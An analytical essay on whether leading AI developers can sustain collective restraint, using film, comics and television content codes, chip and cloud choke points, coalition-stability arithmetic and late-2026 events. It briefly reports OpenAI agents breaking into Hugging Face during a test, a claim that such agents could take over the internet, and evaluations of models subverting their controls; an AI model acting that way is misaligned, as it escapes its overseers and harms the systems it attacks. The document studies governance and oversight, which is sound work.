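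If followers depend on distillation, stronger defences against it should eventually make them fall further behind. There was no sign of this by November 2026. Anthropic had tightened its controls with Fable 5 in June, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the best closed models at its release in November than Kimi K3 had been in July. Moonshot may have collected its training data earlier or found a way around the controls, so this one release is only weak evidence that distillation matters little.

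Successful defences against distillation would also make collective restraint harder. A follower that loses access to the leaders' outputs has to produce its own data and do its own research, so a later pause by the leaders will slow it less. The leaders may therefore have to choose between protecting their lead now and keeping followers dependent enough to stall if the leaders ever pause.

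## What happened to content codes when new firms entered

A company that catches up with the leading AI developers may stay outside any agreement they have made. American film studios, comic-book publishers and television broadcasters faced a similar problem in the twentieth century. Each industry maintained a voluntary content code for decades, then lost the power to enforce it. The film and comics codes depended on a choke point, a stage of supply or distribution that every firm must pass through and where someone can enforce rules on all of them. The Television Code fits this pattern less well because it ended mainly as a result of an antitrust case.

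### Hollywood and its cinemas

In 1921, legislators in 37 American states introduced almost a hundred bills to censor films. The studios had no free-speech defence, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1915 that films didn't qualify. They hired Will Hays, a former Postmaster General, to run a new trade association, and in March 1930 they adopted a Production Code that restricted sex, profanity and sympathy for criminals.

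For four years the code had little effect. A small staff had to review about 500 films a year, and a studio that disliked a decision could appeal to other studios. Ticket sales were falling during the Depression, and racy films sold well.

The code began to work in 1934, although the same few companies dominated Hollywood as in 1930. Catholic bishops had launched the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to avoid indecent films, and the country had about twenty million Catholics. The studios responded by requiring every film released from 1 July 1934 to carry a seal of approval from a new office under Joseph Breen. A member that released a film without the seal faced a $25,000 fine, and members' cinemas would not show the film.

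That last rule gave the seal most of its force. EBSCO's *Antitrust Rulings Force Film Studios to Divest Theaters* lists the five major studios as RKO, Warner Bros., Paramount, Loew's and Twentieth Century-Fox. These studios also distributed films and owned cinemas. They owned only about a sixth of American cinemas, but these included most of the big-city cinemas that showed new films first. Columbia, Universal and United Artists also needed bookings in those big-city cinemas.

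Throughout this period, producers of cheap "exploitation" films ignored the code and sold their films region by region to independent cinemas. *Child Bride* (1938), for example, had a nude scene with a twelve-year-old actress. These producers did the code little damage because they couldn't get their films into the major cinemas.

The government then separated the studios from their cinemas. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The Paramount Decrees* describes its 1938 suit against eight film companies for conspiring to control the industry. The Supreme Court ruled against the companies in 1948, and the decrees that followed forced the major studios to give up their cinemas, which took until the late 1950s. Conant, in *The Paramount Decrees Reconsidered*, says the decrees radically changed how companies marketed films. Independent cinema owners had no stake in the studios' code, and television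 was taking their audience.

Importers and independent producers could now offer those owners something different. Howard Hughes had already shown *The Outlaw* without a seal in the 1940s, but United Artists became the first member of the association to distribute a film without one when it released Otto Preminger's *The Moon Is Blue* in 1953. United Artists was an established firm, but it owned no cinemas and depended on independent producers like Preminger. In 1955 it left the association over Preminger's next challenge to the code, *The Man with the Golden Arm*, a film about heroin addiction, and the large Loew's circuit showed the film anyway.

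The other members loosened the code and found ways around it. They rewrote parts of it in 1956 to allow subjects such as drug addiction. That year Columbia bought a small distributor to release the French film *And God Created Woman*, because Columbia's agreement with the association didn't mention subsidiaries. In 1966 MGM released *Blowup* without a seal under the name of a company it had made up for the purpose. Age ratings replaced the code on 1 November 1968.

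Court rulings are a serious alternative explanation to entry. After the 1948 decision, the Supreme Court held in 1952 that the First Amendment protects films, in a case the importer Joseph Burstyn brought over an Italian film. This made government censorship much less likely, and avoiding it was the studios' main reason for having a code. *The Moon Is Blue* came out in 1953, after both rulings, so its timing can't show which one mattered more.

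Changing taste explains part of the code's decline, since by the 1950s the Legion's condemnation no longer meant a film would fail. But audiences had wanted racier films in the early 1930s too, and the studios imposed the code anyway. The entry of new firms alone explains little, because the code stayed strong for fourteen years alongside outside firms. Newcomers began to threaten the code after 1948, when they could reach good cinemas that the studios didn't control.

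### Comics and their wholesalers

Comic-book publishers adopted their code in October 1954, after Senate hearings on juvenile delinquency and a book by the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham that blamed comics for it. The industry was less concentrated than film, with dozens of publishers, and the code helped to reduce their number. It banned the words "horror" and "terror" from titles, which especially hurt the publisher EC, since *The Vault of Horror* was among its best-known comics.

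Magazine wholesalers supplied the newsstands and drugstores where children bought comics, and most refused to carry a comic without the code's seal. In 1955 EC tried selling a new line of comics without the seal, and wholesalers sent back bundles unopened. EC gave in and joined, but within about a year it had stopped publishing comic books.

Dell, the largest comics publisher, never joined the Comics Code. It published Disney characters and other wholesome titles, so wholesalers trusted it without the code's seal. Its absence did no harm, because an outsider weakens a code only if it wants to sell what the code forbids.

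EC had more success with *Mad*, which it turned from a comic book into a magazine. The code's definition of a comic book excluded magazines, so the same wholesalers carried *Mad* without a seal, and by the early 1970s it was selling about two million copies an issue. In 1964 another publisher, Warren, used the same gap to sell horror comics in magazine form.

In 1971, Marvel became the first leading member to defy the code. The federal health department had asked it for a story about the dangers of drugs. The code didn't mention drugs, but its administrators rejected the story under a general clause on good taste. Marvel published it without the seal in three issues of *The Amazing Spider-Man*. Wholesalers had turned away EC's untested titles, but they carried these issues because *Spider-Man* was one of the most popular comics in the country. The publishers' association revised the code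 that year to allow stories that showed drug use as harmful, and Marvel went back to submitting its comics for approval.

A second sales channel did more lasting damage. In 1973 a New York dealer, Phil Seuling, began supplying specialist comic shops directly from the publishers. The shops couldn't return unsold copies, but they got better terms. Their older customers didn't care about the seal. In the early 1980s new publishers such as Pacific, Eclipse and First sold mainly through these shops. Image, which several of Marvel's most popular artists founded in 1992, also published without the seal.

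The established publishers also used the new channel. DC dropped the seal from *Swamp Thing* in 1984 and later built a line of comics for adults outside the code. The association loosened the rules again in 1989. Marvel left in 2001. DC and Archie, the last two major participants, announced in January 2011 that they were leaving, which ended the code.

No court ruling ended the Comics Code, so the entry of new firms explains more of its decline than it does in the case of film. Readers' tastes also changed, but comic shops helped create the market for adult comics, so the two causes are hard to separate. The decline took almost forty years from Seuling's first deals because publishers still needed the seal for newsstand sales, and they gave it up as those sales shrank.

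### The Television Code

American broadcasters adopted their code in December 1951, when a senator was proposing a national board to report to Congress on the quality of programmes. *The Television Code* (National Association of Radio and Television Broadcasters, 1952) took effect on 1 March 1952 and let stations in good standing display a "Seal of Good Practice". It covered sex, crime and religion on screen, and also limited advertising.

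Three national networks, ABC, CBS and NBC, dominated television. They supplied most evening programmes to local stations called affiliates, which agreed by contract to broadcast the accompanying advertisements. If a network followed the code, its affiliates largely did too. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (1979), more than 93 percent of affiliates in the fifty largest markets subscribed to the code, compared with 77 percent of all stations there. Independent stations must therefore have subscribed much less often. If they made up a third of the total, about 45 percent of them would have subscribed.

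The code's seal had little force. In 1959 a group of stations lost it or gave it up because they wouldn't stop advertising a haemorrhoid remedy, and they stayed on the air. Networks didn't require their affiliates to hold the seal, and viewers hardly noticed it. Network affiliation spread the code's rules but gave no one a convenient way to punish stations that broke them.

The new competitors were independent stations and, from the 1970s, cable channels such as HBO, which reached viewers without a network or a broadcast affiliate. Cable might eventually have weakened the code, but the courts did so first. In 1976 a federal judge in Los Angeles ruled against an early-evening "family hour" that broadcasters had adopted under government pressure, and the broadcasters' association, by then called the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), suspended its programme standards.

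In 1979 the Justice Department sued the National Association of Broadcasters over its advertising rules, arguing that they restricted the supply of advertising time and suppressed price competition. *United States v. National Ass'n of Broadcasters* (Greene, 1982), decided on 3 March, struck down a ban on advertising two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than a minute. The remaining rules needed a trial, but the association settled instead. The *Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1982) took effect on 23 November, and the association abolished the rest of the code in January 1983.

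The settlement didn't require the association to end the whole code. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982) notes that the case didn't cover the code's other subjects and that each broadcaster could still set its own advertising standards. The networks kept their own standards departments. But the association feared further lawsuits and had already stopped enforcing the programme rules. The entry of new firms explains very little of the code's end, because the networks still had most of the evening audience in 1983.

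### Why the choke point mattered more than the number of firms

A simple calculation shows how a code can survive the arrival of new firms. Let s be the share of a product's normal revenue that comes from outlets that insist on approval, and let d be the proportion by which breaking the code raises revenue in all other outlets. A firm that breaks the code earns (1 − s)(1 + d) times what it would earn by complying. Complying pays better if

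(1 − s)(1 + d) < 1, or d < s/(1 − s).

Suppose cinemas that require the seal bring in 70 percent of a film's revenue. An unapproved film would then have to earn more than 3.3 times its normal revenue in the remaining cinemas to be worth making. If the share falls to 30 percent, it needs only about 1.4 times, and the publicity from a scandal might well make up the difference. The number of firms doesn't affect this threshold, so even twenty new producers pose no threat to the code if each still needs the cinemas that require the seal. An existing member can also break the code once it no longer needs those cinemas.

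The outlets must also want to enforce the rule. Studio-owned cinemas gave up some ticket sales by refusing unapproved films, but the studios gained from keeping censors and boycotts away. Independent cinemas bore the same cost for much less benefit. Most comics wholesalers weren't publishers, and they cooperated because retailers and parents were complaining.

*Self-Regulation and the Media* (Campbell, 1999) offers a broader explanation. It reviews self-regulation in film, comics, broadcasting and other media, and attributes success or failure to five factors: industry incentives, the government's ability to regulate, measurable standards, public participation and industry structure. Campbell concludes that self-regulation rarely lives up to the claims made for it, though it has sometimes usefully supplemented regulation. The choke point is part of industry structure, but the threat of government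 action also mattered a great deal in Hollywood after 1952, because a studio that no longer feared censors had less reason to want a code even if it could still enforce one.

### Choke points in AI

AI developers don't need cinemas or wholesalers, because they can sell through their own websites. Apple and Google could remove a chatbot from their phone app stores, but its developer could still reach users through a browser and businesses through a direct connection. The narrow stages in AI are in the supply of chips and data centres, which developers need to train and run their models. Akimitsu measures how concentrated several of these stages are, mostly from 2025 market data.

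| Stage | Leading suppliers | Their share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | 63% together | 1,410 |
| AI chips | Nvidia | about 86% | at least 7,396 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | about 100% together | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 100% | 10,000 |

The figure for AI chips includes only the square of Nvidia's share, so the true index is slightly higher. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory beside an AI chip, and advanced packaging joins the two. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. According to the same paper, Taiwan makes about 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips. But that figure comes from a 2021 report, and TSMC has since begun production in Arizona.

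The AI supply chain is most concentrated far from the developers, where suppliers know least about how a chip will be used. ASML sells lithography machines to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia. Nvidia's customers build those chips into servers for cloud companies, which rent computing power to developers. For ASML to impose a safety rule on a developer, every company in between would have to pass the rule on and check that the next one obeyed it. A cloud company deals with the developer directly and can cut it off the same day, but there are more cloud companies than makers of lithography machines, so the developer has more alternatives.

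### How a supplier could require safety measures

A cloud company could write a safety condition into its rental contracts. Customers would have to show a certificate from an approved auditor before starting a training run above a certain size, much as a film needed Breen's seal before release. The company could suspend the run if the certificate lapsed.

Large training runs would be hard for a cloud company to miss. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second and might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. If the condition applied above 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, a run of that size would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips working for more than three months. A developer could split the work among several cloud companies so that each saw only part of it, and they would have to share records to notice. They would also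 need the developer's cooperation, or an auditor, to learn what it was training.

Nvidia has less control after a sale because the chips keep working. But a frontier developer needs new chips every year, so Nvidia could refuse the next order or withhold software updates and technical support. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every nine months, chips sold under the new terms would make up half of it after nine months and three-quarters after eighteen. Chips sold earlier would stay outside the terms and could still train models somewhat behind the frontier.

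Suppliers could also raise prices instead of refusing to sell. Akimitsu points out that a rise in an input's price raises the buyer's costs in proportion to the input's share of them. If chips made up half the cost of training, a 20 percent surcharge for developers without a certificate would raise their total cost by 10 percent. That might persuade a company with thin margins to get a certificate, but probably not one that expected to win a decisive lead. The same surcharge on gallium, a metal that some chips need in tiny amounts, would be too small to notice. Suppliers of such inputs have power over developers only if they can cut off the supply altogether.

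Cloud companies have dropped customers over their conduct before. In January 2021 Amazon's cloud business suspended Parler, a social network, for failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler went offline but returned about a month later with another host. An AI developer would have much more trouble replacing 30,000 advanced chips than Parler had replacing ordinary servers. Still, Parler was a small customer, and suspending a frontier developer could cost Amazon billions of dollars.

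### Why suppliers may not cooperate

Suppliers earn more when developers train more, so they have an interest in weak terms. A cloud company that imposed strict ones would lose customers to the others, just as a strict rating agency lost business to lenient rivals. The three largest would have to act together, and even then 37 percent of the market would be outside their agreement. Cloud suppliers would therefore need to agree on restraint among themselves before their safety terms could support it among developers. Nvidia could act with less help, but it too would lose sales to competitors such as AMD.

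Many suppliers also compete with the companies they supply, as Google does with Anthropic. Similarly, after the largest comics distributor closed in 1957, the company that later became Marvel had to use a distributor that belonged to DC's owner and limited it to about eight titles a month. A developer whose cloud supplier introduced a safety rule would reasonably wonder whether the rule was meant to protect the public or the supplier's own model.

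No single supplier reaches every developer. Meta and xAI have large data centres of their own, so terms for renting cloud computing would miss much of their training. Nvidia's terms would cover both companies, but not the models that Google trains on chips it designs itself. TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and Google, so it is the closest equivalent to the studios' cinemas. But TSMC has never had to judge whether an AI model is safe, and unlike the studios, which had films as well as cinemas, it has no models of its own to protect from a public backlash.

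A government could order suppliers to impose these conditions. Akimitsu notes that antitrust authorities can't reach the most concentrated stages of the supply chain because those stages are under foreign or state control, and that governments use export controls and industrial policy to contest that control. China refines about 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium. It began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. The price outside China then rose sharply. Government orders would make supplier terms much stronger, but developers would then be obeying regulation instead of regulating themselves.

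### What chips can't control

Controlling the supply of chips does much more to restrict training a model than running one. Running a published model as large as Kimi K3 takes about 18 chips, which is far too few for a supplier to monitor, and many chip owners already have that many. If developers wanted to use supplier terms to keep a dangerous capability from spreading, the terms would have to stop the model's training or the publication of its weights, because they would have almost no effect once the weights had been downloaded.

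Developers could also use Chinese chips, which require no permission from Nvidia or TSMC. Huawei designs AI chips that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can make without ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, though with greater difficulty and at lower performance. Strict terms abroad would increase demand for Huawei's chips, which would help pay for the improvements needed to make them a real substitute. Comic shops grew in much the same way, by serving customers the established channel served badly.

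Smuggling would weaken the terms even where Nvidia's chips remained the best available. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had shut down a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in breach of American controls. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, more than twice the number DeepSeek used to train V3. Those controls carried criminal penalties, while a private supplier could only cancel a contract. But 5,300 chips would take about a year and a half to complete the run of 10^26 operations described above, so smuggling on that scale would help a follower much more than a company trying to take the lead.

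## Which developers must join for restraint to hold

Suppliers of chips and computing power have only limited control over developers that refuse to cooperate, so restraint depends mostly on which developers agree to it. An agreement needs the smallest group of developers that could make it hold without the others. To hold, it has to achieve its aim whatever outsiders do, and each member has to be better off staying than leaving. A larger group is more likely to achieve the aim, but its members usually have more to gain by leaving.

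### The group depends on the harm

One developer can achieve some goals alone. If Google finds a reliable test for deception in AI models and publishes it, its rivals can use the test even if they did nothing to help. But keeping a dangerous capability away from criminals requires restraint from every developer that has it.

Accidents in which a developer loses control of its own model fall between these extremes. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, note that if one risky model has a 1 percent chance of causing such an accident, a second could double the probability. By the same arithmetic, restraint by some developers helps even if others refuse. Suppose five developers each run an independent 2 percent risk every year. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent. If four of them cut their risk to 0.5 percent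 and the fifth refuses, the chance falls to 1 − (0.995⁴ × 0.98), or 3.9 percent. The four would cut the total risk by almost 60 percent without the fifth, but by less if their restraint let the fifth take the lead with a riskier model.

An agreement to prevent accidents during AI development might have to cover developers that have no products on sale. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

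An agreement to slow frontier AI development needs only the leading developers at first. How long it can hold without the others depends on how far behind they are.

### Why stable agreements tend to be small

Economists call a partial agreement stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Let M(k) be what each member gets when k firms have joined, and O(k) what each outsider gets. The agreement is stable if

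M(k) ≥ O(k − 1) and O(k) ≥ M(k + 1).

Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues set out these conditions for price cartels in 1983. The economist Scott Barrett applied them to environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994).

A simple model of this kind has ten identical developers. Each unit of restraint benefits every developer by 1, whoever provides it, and a developer that provides q units loses q²/2. A developer outside the group provides one unit, because providing more would reduce its own net benefit. Members consider the benefit to the whole group, so each member of a group of k provides k units.

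| Members | Total restraint | Each member gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | – |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

A group of four falls apart because each member gets 14 but could get 15.5 by leaving. In a group of three, nobody gains by leaving. Three is the limit for any number of developers, because an extra outsider adds the same amount to what a member gets by staying or by leaving. With ten developers, a group of three raises total restraint from 10 units to only 16, while all ten together would provide 100.

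Barrett finds that, in general, a treaty can keep many members only if it achieves little more than they would have achieved without it. When cooperation would achieve a great deal, staying out and benefiting from the others' efforts becomes too attractive. The problem is probably worse in AI than in Barrett's model, because an outsider would also win customers from developers that held back.

Treaty designers have ways to make larger groups stable. They can write an agreement so that it takes effect only after enough countries have joined, which means a country that stays out may lose the whole benefit. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. Barrett credits those restrictions with much of the treaty's success.

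Fear of a shared catastrophe can also keep a large group cooperating if everyone knows where the danger begins. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in 2012 with groups of ten people who would all lose money unless they contributed enough between them. Groups that knew the exact amount usually reached it, while groups that knew only a range usually fell short. AI developers are like the groups that fell short, because nobody knows how capable a model would have to be to cause a catastrophe.

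### How soon outsiders would overtake

If a group of developers slows down, the time outsiders take to catch up is the gap between them divided by the difference in their pace. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a follower with a three-month lag is 3.5 points behind. If the leaders halve their pace to 7 points a year and the follower continues at 14, the follower gains 7 points a year and catches up in six months. With a six-month lag, it starts 7 points behind and takes a year.

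The 14 points cancel out of this calculation. If the leaders slow to a fraction a of the normal pace and the followers continue at a fraction b, then

time until overtaken = lag / (b − a).

| Leaders' pace | Followers' pace | Three-month lag | Six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 3 months | 6 months |
| Half | Full | 6 months | 12 months |
| Three-quarters | Full | 12 months | 24 months |
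| Half | Three-quarters | 12 months | 24 months |
| Half | Half | Never | Never |

These catch-up times make the leaders' restraint look more effective than it is. If the followers don't slow down, the leaders can delay the frontier by no more than the followers' lag, whether they stop completely or slow down slightly for years. Suppose that followers with a three-month lag catch up after six months. The best model in the world is then as good as it would have been after three months without the slowdown. From then on the followers advance at full speed, so the frontier stays three months behind where it would have been.

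With outsiders three or four months behind, the leaders could delay critical capabilities by perhaps that long, which is much less than advocates of a slowdown want. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach those capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

A slowdown by the leaders could last longer if followers also slowed, as they might without new models to copy. If the leaders halved their pace and followers three months behind dropped to three-quarters of theirs, the leaders would stay ahead for twelve months. By then the frontier would be six months behind where it would otherwise have been.

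The leaders may also be able to slow down without being overtaken. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If Anthropic has doubled its pace and its followers haven't, it could halve its pace and keep its lead, because it would then be moving at their speed. But followers also use AI for research, and if they have accelerated just as much, the times in the table still apply.

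### How competitor clauses spread a defection

An outsider can also undermine restraint without overtaking anyone, through the competitor clauses in other developers' safety policies. Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, found such clauses in at least six of the thirteen policies that existed in October 2025. Some are explicit, and others work indirectly through how a company defines dangerous capability.

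| Company and version | What could justify weaker safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer builds or releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, announce the change, add no meaningful risk and stay more protective than the rival |
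| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with similar capabilities have weaker security | No detailed test |
| Meta, February 2025 | The harm could happen without Meta's model | No detailed test |
| Microsoft and Amazon, February 2025 | Existing tools may already give similar help | No detailed test |

These policies have mostly come to depend more on what rivals do. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. Anthropic added the broader clause in October 2024, then rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Google DeepMind moved slightly the other way in September 2025, when it removed a line that made its adoption of its policy's protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

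Suppose an outsider releases a model that has almost no safeguards and can help an amateur make a pathogen. Meta's policy defines a critical risk as one that wouldn't occur "without this particular model", so a similar Meta model might no longer count as critical. OpenAI could reduce its safeguards until they were only slightly better than the outsider's. A developer with a clause like Anthropic's of 2025 could then cite both OpenAI and the outsider to justify lowering its own safeguards. Every company would be following its published policy, and none of the clauses that Williams and colleagues quote requires a company to restore its safeguards if the outsider strengthens its own.

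The companies' reasoning is sensible but limited. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, an expensive safeguard protects nobody and puts the developer at a disadvantage. In theory, a threat to relax safeguards could deter rivals from relaxing theirs, much as the threat of a price war deters cheating in a cartel. But the threat would deter only a rival that cares about the resulting danger, because the public would suffer most of the harm and an outsider indifferent to safety would lose very little.

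Williams and colleagues also doubt that companies can tell when their clauses apply. A company would have to assess a rival's model and the safeguards it can't fully see, and show that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk. For misuse, this last step assumes that criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using two models together. For harms such as bad medical advice, the reasoning fails because the harm grows with the number of users. If a developer with 5 percent of users drops a safeguard and all its rivals follow, twenty times as many people lose the protection.

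Competitor clauses can therefore increase the number of developers that must join an agreement for it to hold. Four developers with 95 percent of users between them would still need the fifth to join if its conduct gave them grounds, under those clauses, to weaken their own safeguards.

### The call to pace the frontier

The clearest test of these ideas began in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately, but doesn't call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

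Amodei went further on 12 September. He wrote that AI's growing role in building its successors had greatly accelerated progress since the summer, and that a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
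2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

Rival chief executives agreed within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed with the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's access for evaluators. He said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026).

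Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined to join the call for a coordinated approach. In a post reported in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he wrote that each developer already had the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models safely.

Two weeks later Zuckerberg shaped the agreement that the industry did sign. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea for the White House accord of 29 September to Zuckerberg's conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg circulated the draft and that Nvidia's chief executive helped gather support. Microsoft and Amazon had representatives at the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed.

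According to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), the accord has fewer than 400 words and four substantive points, including internal controls against cyber, biological and chemical threats and a promise that companies' AI systems won't hack others "in unintended ways". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord fits Barrett's finding quite well, because the text that both Meta and the supporters of pacing could sign committed them to much less than Amodei had asked for.

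On 12 October Meta released models that *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) describes as the company's most capable to date. In *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, Forlini (2026) treated the release as the end of any hope of pacing, reasoning that coordination fails if one party doesn't comply. Forlini also asked whether pacing had ever been realistic.

### What each company had done by December

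| Developer | Response to the pacing proposal | Action by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed it | Gave METR extensive access for an assessment, with the right to redact |
| OpenAI | Agreed | Signed terms with four outside assessors and put off its stock market listing |
| Google | Agreed in principle | Signed the accord |
| xAI | Agreed | Signed the accord |
| Meta | Declined | Drafted and signed the accord, and released Muse Wonder |

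None of the five developers announced a limit on how fast it would improve its models. The proposal made the most progress on evaluators, but Google and xAI had no publicly known programme like Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows the value and limits of such access. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic's redactions of the evidence were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a legitimate reason when the aim is to slow frontier development, but the redactions also prevent the public and Anthropic's rivals from checking the reasoning.

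OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's work includes looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests.

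This is much less access than an employee has. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

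Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the promise. The terms do offer some real protection, since OpenAI can't demand that Apollo remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can say publicly when redactions weaken its conclusions.

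In December, the accord's six signatories agreed to deadlines. Besides hiring auditors, they would form internal safety teams and publish plans for technical controls by the end of the year, and aim for a board review by the end of January. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The public record up to December shows no sign that progress at the frontier slowed. Anthropic's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose seven points between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2, which came out about two months later. The usual gain over two months is two to three points. This doesn't prove that Anthropic ignored its own advice, because both scores have a margin of error and the company may have done much of the work on the newer model before Amodei's essay.

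### How much Meta's refusal mattered

Meta's refusal probably mattered less than Forlini suggests. Neither Meta nor the companies that favoured an agreement to slow down had made one. Meta's new model was also some way behind the leaders. Artificial Analysis scored the standard version of Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

The leaders could have slowed down for a few months even if a close follower hadn't joined them. Meta's Muse Spark was about two months behind the leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it was released in April. If Meta was still that close in September, the other four could have halved their pace for about four months before Meta overtook them. Including Meta wouldn't have given them much longer, because Moonshot was only about three months behind and hadn't agreed to slow down either.

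Meta's refusal may have done more damage by giving the others a reason not to start slowing down. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) interview with CFR's Connor Martin, describes the leading developers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without an assurance that the others won't take advantage. But Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same dilemma with each other, and Meta's agreement wouldn't have solved it, because they would still have needed to settle on a pace of development and a way to verify it.

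### The case against a coordinated slowdown

Zuckerberg argues that a company worried about its model can simply hold it back. He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, and added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." He also pointed to the "significant liability" that developers face for harm. His argument is reasonable for ordinary product safety, where customers can sue and a company can tolerate a short delay. It works less well for a disaster too large for any company to pay for, or for a developer that expects a less careful rival to build the same system anyway.

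Zuckerberg also proposed that developers commit most of their computing power to serving people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself. This would also be a form of restraint, and an auditor with access to a company's computing records could check it more easily than a promise to be careful. Meta, which has billions of users to serve, would find this commitment easier to keep than a company that mainly sells advanced models. Zuckerberg's broader objection, made in an August essay that Nolan (2026) reports on, is that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI.

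David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, suspects that the leaders want rules that protect their position. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have both warned that a slowdown could preserve the leaders' advantage. The catch-up arithmetic partly supports them. If everyone halves their pace, a follower 3.5 points behind stays 3.5 points behind, but its lag grows from three months to six because it needs twice as long to gain the same 3.5 points. If only the leaders slow down, they give up their advantage. Sacks's suspicion is therefore strongest when the leaders want rules that also bind their followers, and those rules would also delay the frontier longest.

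Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that otherwise their proposal would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election tactic. By December neither had publicly done so. That counts against them, but it doesn't prove they were insincere, because sincere companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also wait for each other. OpenAI did give something up when it postponed its stock market listing, a delay Altman attributed to how much safety work remained.

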